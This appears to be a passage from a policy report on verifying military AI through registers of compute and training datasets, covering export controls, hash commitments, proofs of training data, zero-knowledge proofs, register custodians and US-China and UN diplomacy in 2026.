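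Suppose a company exports 200,000 thermal images of tanks that it labelled for a guided missile's seeker. It would very likely need a licence, because the missile is on the munitions list and the images enable the missile to recognise its target. A general learning algorithm used on the same project would normally not need one, because it has too many other uses to count as "required". Images in the public domain are also generally exempt, even if a missile maker downloads them.

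Further rules, known as catch-all controls, can cover unlisted items. They apply if the item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Selling civilian driving footage to an army for a driverless vehicle could therefore need a licence if the army's country is under such an embargo, but could go ahead without one otherwise.

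Ukraine applies its own controls to Avengers Labs. Resolution 310 lists databases and AI models as military goods, and the defence ministry may export them with a permit from the State Export Control Service. Officials should therefore have a file on each British company. But only the model weights leave Ukraine, so a register that recorded only exports of data could show no transfer, even after a dozen companies had taken home models trained on 5 million frames.

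SIPRI finds several gaps in how these controls work in practice:

- States interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same dataset may need a licence in one country and not in another.
- Data usually cross borders electronically, where customs officers can't see them. Authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to find violations.
- Some companies and researchers don't realise that they are exporters, or that the rules cover their data.
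- General-purpose datasets can end up in weapons, but controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.
- No international rule says which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify especially strict controls.

SIPRI suggests that governments publish guidance on when data meet the tests and state which uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests adding technologies such as facial recognition to the control lists, with technical parameters that would make the related datasets easier to classify. These changes would also help a register, since officials in different countries would be more likely to classify the same dataset the same way. Agreement may be slow, though. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the international control regimes as under significant strain in 2025, with states increasingly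 imposing new controls on their own.

Even under better export rules, governments would record only what crosses a border. An army that films its own exercises, labels the footage itself and uses it to train its own drones never applies for an export licence, so the dataset would not appear in export records.

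## How a dataset register could be checked

If an army films and labels its own exercises, the footage would appear in a register of datasets only when the army declared it, and other states would want to check that declaration. Counting works for chips but is not enough for datasets, because anyone can copy them. A ministry can show inspectors all 5 million frames it declared while keeping another 2 million on a hidden drive, and a contractor may have a full copy of both sets.

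Copying doesn't stop inspectors from testing whether an entry is correct, but it makes completeness much harder to test than for chips.

### Four files and one fingerprint

To test correctness, officials need to know that the files an inspector sees today are the ones the holder registered last year. The holder can let them check this by attaching a commitment, or fingerprint, of the files to the entry. The usual way to commit to many files at once is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

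Suppose a dataset consists of four pictures, each stored together with its label: a tank, a howitzer, a radar and a lorry.

1. The holder runs each file through a public hash function, H, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. This gives four hashes, h1 to h4.
2. The holder joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
3. The holder hashes those two results together, which gives the root = H(h12, h34).
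4. The root goes into the register with the date and the number of files. The pictures stay with the holder.

A year later, an inspector asks to see file 3, the radar. The holder hands over the picture with its label, plus two hashes, h4 and h12. The inspector hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this root equals the registered one, the picture and its label were in the set on the day of registration and have not changed since. The holder can't substitute a different picture, because finding one that leads to the same root would take more computation than anyone can perform. The inspector learns nothing about the other three pictures except the hashes h4 and h12.

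The method works just as well for large sets, because doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each check. For a set of 5 million frames, the holder would hand over 23 hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte, with each frame.

Inspectors can then check a sample of frames for missing files and wrong labels, just as they would sample chips. They have to pick the frames after the holder registers the root, because a holder who knew the choice in advance could prepare those frames properly and fill the rest of the set with junk data.

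### What the root leaves open

The root prevents the holder from changing the labels unnoticed after registration, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. If the holder registered a picture of a howitzer with the label "lorry", the hashes will still match, and someone has to look at the picture to notice the false label. A holder could also register accurate labels and train with a second, secret set.

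The root also doesn't show that the holder has no other data. If officials collected every hash, not just the root, they could at least spot identical files in two holders' entries, which would reveal some copying. But changing a single pixel in an image would prevent a match, so this check would only catch people who weren't trying to hide their copying.

Finally, an army may use a model that was not trained on the registered dataset. A ministry could register a million pictures of lorries and train its drones on other data.

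### Tying a model to its data

Yonadav Shavit, who made the chip-directory proposal, addressed this last problem with Choi and Duvenaud. Their 2023 paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. They mention rival countries with militarily significant AI among those who might need one.

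The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run. It contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the snapshots of the model's weights that developers routinely save during training. The verifier then makes several checks.

One concerns the starting point. Training normally begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a cheat could exploit both. For example, a cheat could start a fake run from weights that are already close to those of the forbidden model. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order, from the hashes of the data:

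seed = H(hashes of all the data, a random number chosen by the developer)

If the developer later changes even one bit of one file, the seed changes, and so does the whole order. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. The paper suggests using a hash tree for this, so the root recorded in a register could also be used to compute the seed.

The verifier also tests whether each snapshot "remembers" the data that the developer claims to have just used. Models do slightly better on examples they have seen, and the effect is strongest immediately afterwards:

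memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

If the transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of an example should jump between the last snapshot before it trains on that example and the first one after. The verifier needs to test only about 1 per cent of the data. Where snapshots look suspicious, the verifier repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, as in Shavit's replay scheme.

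Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 snapshots. They also examined published snapshots of the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion weights. The tests detected transcripts that the researchers had faked by joining two training runs or by inventing snapshots in between, as well as cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data in a segment. The new tests required 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training itself, plus the computation for any repeated segments.

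Secret additions are harder to catch, and a verifier of military AI would worry about them most. The memorisation test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating a training segment reveals them, even when the extra data make up only 5 per cent of it, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. An unusually large change in the weights may indicate which one to repeat. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection. They call their methods an opening proposal and don't claim that the methods are provably secure.

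A drone's recognition model is not too large for the test. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, a fifth of the 3 × 10^19 in the earlier drone example. But every experiment used text, and the main run made just under one pass through its data. The drone engineers made a hundred passes through their frames, and after the first few the model has been trained on every frame. Choi and colleagues found the jump in memorisation in a run with two passes, but they expect the test may need changes for image models. Their check of the data order also requires at least two snapshots per pass, or at least 200 for the drone model.

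The larger obstacle is that the verifier sees everything, including the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier whom the developer trusts to keep secrets, but two rival armies have no such verifier. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they say would be difficult.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that a model with a certain fingerprint was trained on a dataset with a certain fingerprint. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formulated the idea and demonstrated it on logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues,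 2024) extended it to the family of models that includes those used for image recognition. More recently, *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covered recurrent networks, and *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) covered a popular method for tables of figures.

In 2025 it became possible to prove at least small parts of a language model's training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts an existing model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model does on text that an auditor picks after the developer has fixed the weights, but it does not prove the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) presents an unbuilt design for proving very large training runs.

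| Work | What the proof covers | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Training on a committed dataset | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per training step |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one sample | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |
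| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A whole training run | None yet | Estimated at 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training |

A proof from Liao's system can be checked in under four seconds. The difficulty is producing enough proofs to cover a whole training run. The drone engineers show their model 100 million frames in total. If each training step handled 256 frames and took 15 minutes to prove, one machine would need 11 years to produce the proofs, whereas a single server trained the model in half a day.

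The proofs would be no more practical for the command-staff model. A billion tokens of doctrine and old reports make 500,000 samples of 2,000 tokens each. At about 800 seconds per sample, the upper end of Liao's figures, the proofs would take about 110,000 chip-hours. The training took 288 chip-hours, for a model with five times as many weights, though on faster chips. Many chips could share the work, but few ministries would pay several hundred times the price of training to reassure a rival.

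Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid this overhead by proving only random samples of the computation. Before training, the developer would publish the hash-tree root of the dataset, along with fingerprints of the initial weights and the training procedure. During training, the chips would record fingerprints of their intermediate results, and devices on the network cables would independently record the traffic between servers. An auditor could then pick any step and demand a proof that it matched the records. If an error affected 1 per cent of a set of results, 4,605 random checks would have about a one in 10^20 chance of missing it.

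They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. One basic problem is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step, where the weights change, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Existing systems prove a version with rounded numbers. The design is also meant for the initial training of large models, so it would have to be extended to cover a reinforcement-learning phase at the end. For now, a register could require a hash-tree root from every holder, but not a zero-knowledge proof for every model.

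### Testing the finished model

A verifier who has no transcript can still test the model. "Membership inference" tests try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model's error on that example is suspiciously low. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute the use of a specific record, particularly in large models. It cites theoretical arguments for this and gives no error rates for current models. In the experiments on GPT-2, memorisation of an example peaked right after the model trained on it and then faded, which suggests one reason the tests are unreliable.

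Testing many examples together may work better than testing one. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the frames a model trained on and 50 per cent of the frames it didn't. A flag on one frame is then weak evidence that the model trained on it. For 1,000 frames, the verifier would expect about 600 flags if the model had trained on them and 500 if it hadn't, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This calculation assumes that the frames are independent, so it would not hold for 1,000 frames from the same minute of video. A model might also do well on the frames because it trained on other footage of the same tanks. To rule that out, the verifier needs to compare the results with those for similar frames that the developer certainly never had.

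If Ukraine suspected a company of training on leaked combat footage, it could meet that condition because it has plenty of frames it never released. Ukraine would need access to the model, but not necessarily to its weights. Liang and colleagues note that their system could prove a model's error on a single challenge text without revealing the weights, although they built it for language models.

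Membership tests have a more fundamental limit as a check on whether a register is complete, because the verifier must already have the data to test for it. A test can show that someone used a dataset the verifier knows about, but it can't reveal one the verifier has never seen.

### Looking for data that nobody declared

Encrypted files look like random numbers, so inspectors searching for undeclared datasets can't tell a drive full of tank pictures from a drive full of payroll records without the key. Reinhold suggests inspecting data while developers prepare them for training, because the files have to be unencrypted at that stage for people to see the tanks and draw boxes around them.

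Labelling is a sensible stage to inspect, and an inspector in the room would also see whether the data were being labelled honestly. But inspectors have to know where the room is, which may be hard to find out because a team of four fits in an ordinary office.

Reinhold also discusses the measurable traces that IT facilities leave. These are more useful for finding data centres than datasets. At 200 kilobytes a frame, 5 million labelled frames take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox and needs a few watts to read. Even a million hours of drone video, at about one gigabyte an hour, would fit on 50 large hard drives in a single cabinet. Verifiers will not find storage that small with satellites or electricity meters, so they have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies.

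### Proving that something does not exist

These difficulties add up to a serious objection to registering datasets at all. A state can prove that it has a dataset by producing it, but it has no way to prove that it lacks one. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Chips have the same problem in principle, but factory records limit how many could be missing, and nobody keeps a comparable count of data such as pictures of tanks.

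The best reply is that a state doesn't have to prove it has no secret data if it can prove that its models were trained only on registered data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft, applies this idea to a bank that authorises certain records. The trainer proves that each example it used belongs to the authorised set, without showing the auditor any of the examples. The method covers only linear and logistic regression. *ZKPROV* (2025) links language models to authorised datasets, and reduces the computation needed by not proving every training step.

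A weaker version limits the share of the training data that can be of a given kind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a claim that a public classifier, itself a small AI model, flags less than a certain share of the data. The auditor would check this on random samples. Two states could agree on a classifier that recognises weapons data, but even a low limit could allow a lot of it in a large dataset. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a 1 per cent limit would allow up to 100 billion, a hundred times as much as the ministry's whole collection of doctrine and reports.

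If every declared model were tied to declared data, a state could not use a secret dataset to train a declared model. To benefit from the dataset, it would have to train an undeclared model, which requires chips. The dataset register would not reveal that training, so detecting it would depend on the chip register.

### How much rests on the chip register

This division of labour could work for the largest models, which take thousands of chips to train. If those chips are on the register and the usage account is good enough, a data centre's operator could show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart describe as the end point of such accounting. A secret dataset of trillions of tokens would then be almost useless, because its owner could not train on it unnoticed.

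The division fails for the command-staff and drone models, because neither the register nor a usage account would detect such small training jobs. Registering datasets looked attractive partly because chip registers miss small military models, so it is awkward that the best defence of a dataset register depends on monitoring chips.

The reply also understates the danger of data that nobody has used yet. Nuclear inspectors care about a secret stock of plutonium even if its owner hasn't built a bomb. A state with 5 million undeclared frames could keep its promise for years and then train a model within days, giving the other side almost no warning.

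For drones, inspectors would have to check the link to declared data on the weapon itself. They could hash the model stored on a drone, as Mittelsteadt proposes for approved code, and look for the hash in the dataset register's list of models. If it isn't there, the army has trained or acquired a model it didn't declare, and the check would show this however few chips the model took to train. The army could still swap the software after the inspectors leave. A rival might run the same comparison on a drone it had shot down, if the memory survived and the model wasn't encrypted, but by then any undeclared model would already be in use.

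## Who would hold the register, and what militaries would have to reveal

A rival could look up the model from a captured drone in a dataset register only if the army that owned the drone had already declared its models and data. The fifth premise is that states will accept this disclosure, even though armies have good reasons to avoid it. Whether they accept it depends on what each entry would reveal and who could read it.

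### Why proof of compliance can weaken a state

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a trade-off in monitoring helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough of its rival's forces to know the rival is keeping its promise, but it might also see weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating but too little to help an attacker, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

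The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a satellite can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector must enter a plant that may be full of commercial secrets. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. The building is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and an army, and monitors outside can't distinguish these uses.

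The details that make a register entry checkable are often the ones that make it dangerous to disclose. If an army declares only that it has 30,000 chips, it reveals little, but inspectors have no site to visit to check the claim. If it declares 10,000 chips in a specific hall at a specific address, inspectors can go and count them, but an enemy can also use the address to target them with a missile.

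### What each entry would give away

Disclosing a cluster's address would give an adversary a target. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, but their silos were built to withstand attack, and their submarines on patrol had no fixed location to disclose. A data centre is an ordinary building with its cooling equipment and transformers in the open. An army with 30,000 chips at three sites could lose most of its computing power in one night of strikes.

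Registering a site's address reveals less if a rival already knows where the site is. Satellites can find the largest sites but can't show which tenant uses them, so for a large commercial site the sensitive information is the tenant's identity. Small sites are protected by being inconspicuous, and registration would remove that protection.

Chip counts and connections show how large a model the army could train and how fast. Daley warns that if monitors also collect data on utilisation and network traffic, they may learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. A series of reports reveals more than a single report does. The draft treaty requires an update at least every 90 days, so a rival could see chips accumulating at one site and infer that a big project was about to start. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival might infer from the stored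 reports years later, with better tools.

Label categories show what an army's sensors can recognise and what they may miss. Suppose a drone dataset has categories for six types of air-defence launcher but not for the enemy's newest one. The enemy would have a good idea from the register which launcher to send to the front and which six to imitate with decoys. Listing only "air defence" would avoid this, but broad categories make some promises impossible to check. If states had banned datasets of individual soldiers' faces, an entry listing only "people" would not show whether an army had one.

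The size of an army's datasets indicates its readiness. If its collection of labelled frames of landing craft grows from 5,000 to 500,000 in a year, a neighbour planning a landing will notice. A collection with only a few hundred frames of snow suggests that the army's drones may perform poorly in winter.

States sometimes want to publish such figures. Ukraine advertises its 5 million frames because a large number attracts allies, and an army might publish a large chip count to deter a rival. But it would resist disclosing entries that show where it is weak, so voluntary disclosure will tend to exaggerate strength.

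### Four possible custodians

Suppose an army declares 20,000 chips at a site whose electricity use suggests 26,000. The consequences depend on who keeps the register.

| Custodian | Who sees the entries | Why others might trust it | Response to the 6,000 extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Its own officials | They would have little reason to | An internal correction |
| Bilateral exchange | The two parties | Each checks the other | A private query, then inspection or withdrawal |
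| International agency | Agency staff, with summaries for members | Staff from many countries and common rules | A request for an explanation, an inspection and a report to its members |
| Independent body | Possibly everyone | It has no army and no chips | Publication, but no right to enter the site |

If a state kept its own register, rivals would learn nothing from it. It would still be a useful start, because a government needs accurate national records before it can share them. The United States and Malaysia are collecting some of this information for other reasons, though mostly not about armed forces.

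A bilateral exchange needs only two countries, and Lamberth and Scharre's review of past agreements in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) finds that the fewer countries an agreement needs, the more feasible it is. Each side can also respond to a discrepancy simply by withholding its own data. That threat may keep both sides honest, but carrying it out ends the exchange when they most need information. Two parties alone also can't account for chips that their armies use in third countries, and Daley concedes that a working system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

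Daley's own design adds a secretariat that the United States and China would run jointly. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would request "managed access", a visit on terms that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Otherwise, they would argue about the rules as well as the facts in a case like the 6,000 extra chips. The draft treaty's executive council, on which both powers have a veto, might have trouble acting against either of them.

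An international agency could hold the register for many states at once. The IAEA shows that governments will let such an agency into sensitive plants, but its full inspections apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries with the most advanced military AI, which would be more like asking the IAEA to keep accounts of the American and Russian arsenals. The agency's inspectors would also come from many countries, and a host country would worry about what they told their own governments.

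A precedent for the independent body is a proposed non-profit organisation that would publish a register of chips by default. Publication suits commercial chips, since companies often boast about their data centres. But a public register of military chips would give an army's enemies a list of targets, including enemies that had disclosed nothing in return. The body would probably do better to compare public evidence, such as satellite images and procurement records, with whatever states chose to announce.

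For military clusters, the bilateral exchange with a small joint staff looks the most plausible of these options, because each side gets something of equal value for the secrets it reveals. But it would not help Ukraine's neighbours or the dozens of other countries that can train a model for a drone.

### Opening sealed entries only on challenge

A state could reduce what it reveals by handing over its whole register in sealed form and opening entries only when someone challenges them. The commitments described earlier for datasets make this possible:

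1. The state writes an entry for each military site, with its address and number of chips.
2. It adds a long secret random number to each entry and hashes the result. Without the random number, a rival could simply guess. With 500 possible addresses and up to 100,000 chips at each, there are only 50 million combinations to try.
3. It gives the other side the hashes, which show how many sites it has declared but not where they are.
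4. The other side may make a few challenges a year. It can pick a sealed entry at random or name a place that it finds suspicious. The state then hands over the entry and its random number, the other side recomputes the hash, and inspectors visit the site.

A challenger can test whether the register is complete by naming a site. The accused state then has to produce an entry for that site that it sealed before the challenge. If it has none and inspectors find a cluster there, it can't add the site afterwards and claim to have declared it all along. But the accused state also learns from the challenge that someone has found the site, and it may work out how.

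Random challenges test whether the entries are correct, but when there are few sites, a reliable test reveals a large share of them. Suppose a state has 40 military sites and has lied about four of them. If the other side opens four entries, it has a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Opening twelve raises the chance to 78 per cent. To get above 95 per cent it has to open 21, and by then it knows more than half of the addresses. In a register of 100,000 chips, by contrast, inspectors could learn a lot from 300 checks while seeing only 0.3 per cent of the entries. Sealing the entries doesn't remove the trade-off between detection and secrecy for sites, but it lets states choose how quickly they reveal the addresses.

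In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a "cryptographic escrow" for North Korea, whose appeal was that it allowed gradual disclosure. North Korea would commit to a complete declaration of its nuclear sites at the outset and reveal the contents in steps as negotiations progressed. It never made such a declaration, so the proposal is a precedent only for the design. The practical precedents are more modest, such as the covers that crews put over warheads during New START inspections.

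Some entries might never need to be shown to a person. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, suggests that a state could commit to its computations and later bring the data to a secure, neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Code that both have inspected would check the data against the commitments and report only whether they meet the agreed rules. A human inspector would remember what he saw, but both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it passes on nothing else. Such a check might establish that a registered dataset contained no soldiers' faces without revealing its other categories.

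The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which each party kept its data hidden from the others. It relied on confidential computing, a set of security features in commercial chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models but warns against trusting them with state secrets if a country like the United States or China is trying to break in. The neutral data centre would need stronger protection, and it could check only the data that a state brought to it.

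### Would states agree to any of this?

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. That is discouraging for efforts to control targeting software, which armies are buying because they think it works. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think states might limit particular uses if the rule is clear and they can verify compliance. They also find that an agreement's legal form matters little to its success. States comply mostly because they fear that others will answer a violation in kind.

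One possible way around the transparency problem is to regulate something that outsiders can see. Countries worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including those that people steer. No country would then have to reveal its software or list its training data. Several missile treaties used this method, limiting whole classes of missile because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But such a ban would be much wider than one on autonomous swarms, and armies that depend on cheap piloted drones would be unlikely to accept it.

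Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on compute can work even if some chips slip through, because a cheater has to gather a large number of them. But their recommendations are mainly a strategy for the United States, and include keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A country targeted by that strategy has little reason to give Washington a list of its military clusters.

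*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and co-authors, is more hopeful about the technology. Its deliberately pessimistic assumptions are that developers can train large models across many small data centres, training methods improve quickly, armies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. It still concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. For AI-enabled weapons, it rates the prospects as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years. If this is right, the security risk of disclosure could fall a good deal for a classified cluster and much less for a drone. The estimate depends on states investing in verification hardware and trusting it inside their data centres.

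Daley doubts that better instruments would settle the matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive checks.

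Opponents of a complete test ban also pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same with compute. Someone will always be able to describe a training run that the monitors might miss, and politicians who dislike the agreement can demand that the monitors catch that run too.

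According to Daley, fear of spying leads a state to restrict its data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics abroad and at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis software can make this worse because it helps a monitor find both violations and secrets in the same records. Daley would require the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. People should also test monitoring systems by trying to evade them before governments commit to treaty positions. A group of scientists did similar work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

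This assumes that each side wants warning of what the other is doing. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would have no reason to give that warning.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that waiting for better conditions is risky, because restraint becomes harder once armies have built a technology into their plans. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 experts, including people from AI companies, to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including one that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. A second conference, in partnership with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is due in April 2027.

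Shaw and colleagues argue persuasively for acting early, but their argument does not make the case for registers. They focus on nuclear and biological dangers, and they think the most important effects of AI may come more through the systems it changes than through objects that can be counted.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to add greatly to a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. A government that shares this view will see little benefit in limits and a lot of harm in disclosure.

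### A voluntary first step

Those who think states won't accept inspections fall back on confidence-building measures. Scharre and Lamberth call these "low hanging fruit" that could get states used to cooperating. Their main example is an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would regulate conduct that everyone can watch, so no state would have to disclose what is inside its ships or aircraft. Scharre has also written a report on confidence-building measures with Michael Horowitz, *AI and International Stability*.

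A yearly statement about compute and data would ask for a little more. It could contain:

- the total computing power that the armed forces own, in H100-equivalents and rounded to the nearest 5,000, with long leases listed separately
- the number of sites in a few size bands, without addresses
- the broad categories of labelled data they hold, such as land vehicles, aircraft, ships, underwater sound and people
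- whether any weapon in service uses a model trained on each category
- an office that answers questions about the figures

The register should list data on people as a separate category, because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans. An army could disclose that it holds such data without saying how many frames it has or where it filmed them.

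If a country reported 20,000 H100-equivalents one year and 45,000 the next, its neighbours could ask why. They could also compare the totals with budgets and known purchases. But a state could leave out a secret cluster at almost no risk, and it could stop reporting in a crisis. The statement would therefore be less informative about governments that don't want to reassure others.

It might be more valuable as practice. Before filling it in, officials have to decide whether a weapons laboratory's supercomputer counts and how to treat a commercial site that an army rents for three months. Two governments that had compared their answers for several years would find a binding register easier to negotiate. They would also know whether they could keep even these figures accurate.

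### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for the two countries to alert each other to incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The dialogue is intended to "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing used the term "AI". Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November.

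Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods reveals how developers examine models, but not what armies own.

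After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese wording was broader. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

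Registers would do little to verify a promise to keep humans involved in major operations, because neither chips nor training data show whether an officer approves an attack.

Most UN work on military AI concerns autonomous weapons. A conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November with a mandate to draw up an international instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts drafting it will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among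 the opponents of regulation. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument. These elements concern what a weapon does once someone has activated it, so an eventual treaty might give states more reason to inspect weapons than to count the chips used to train them.

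Other forums have avoided the subject. A Russian resolution on AI governance passed another General Assembly committee in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but it leaves out military use, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document, as Shaw and colleagues note. New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their nuclear forces, expired in February without a replacement.

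No proposal to exchange figures on military compute or datasets appears in the public statements from the US–China meetings and the Geneva conference, though a government may have raised the idea in private. If the two countries ever published a yearly total, they could use the incident channel to ask each other about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
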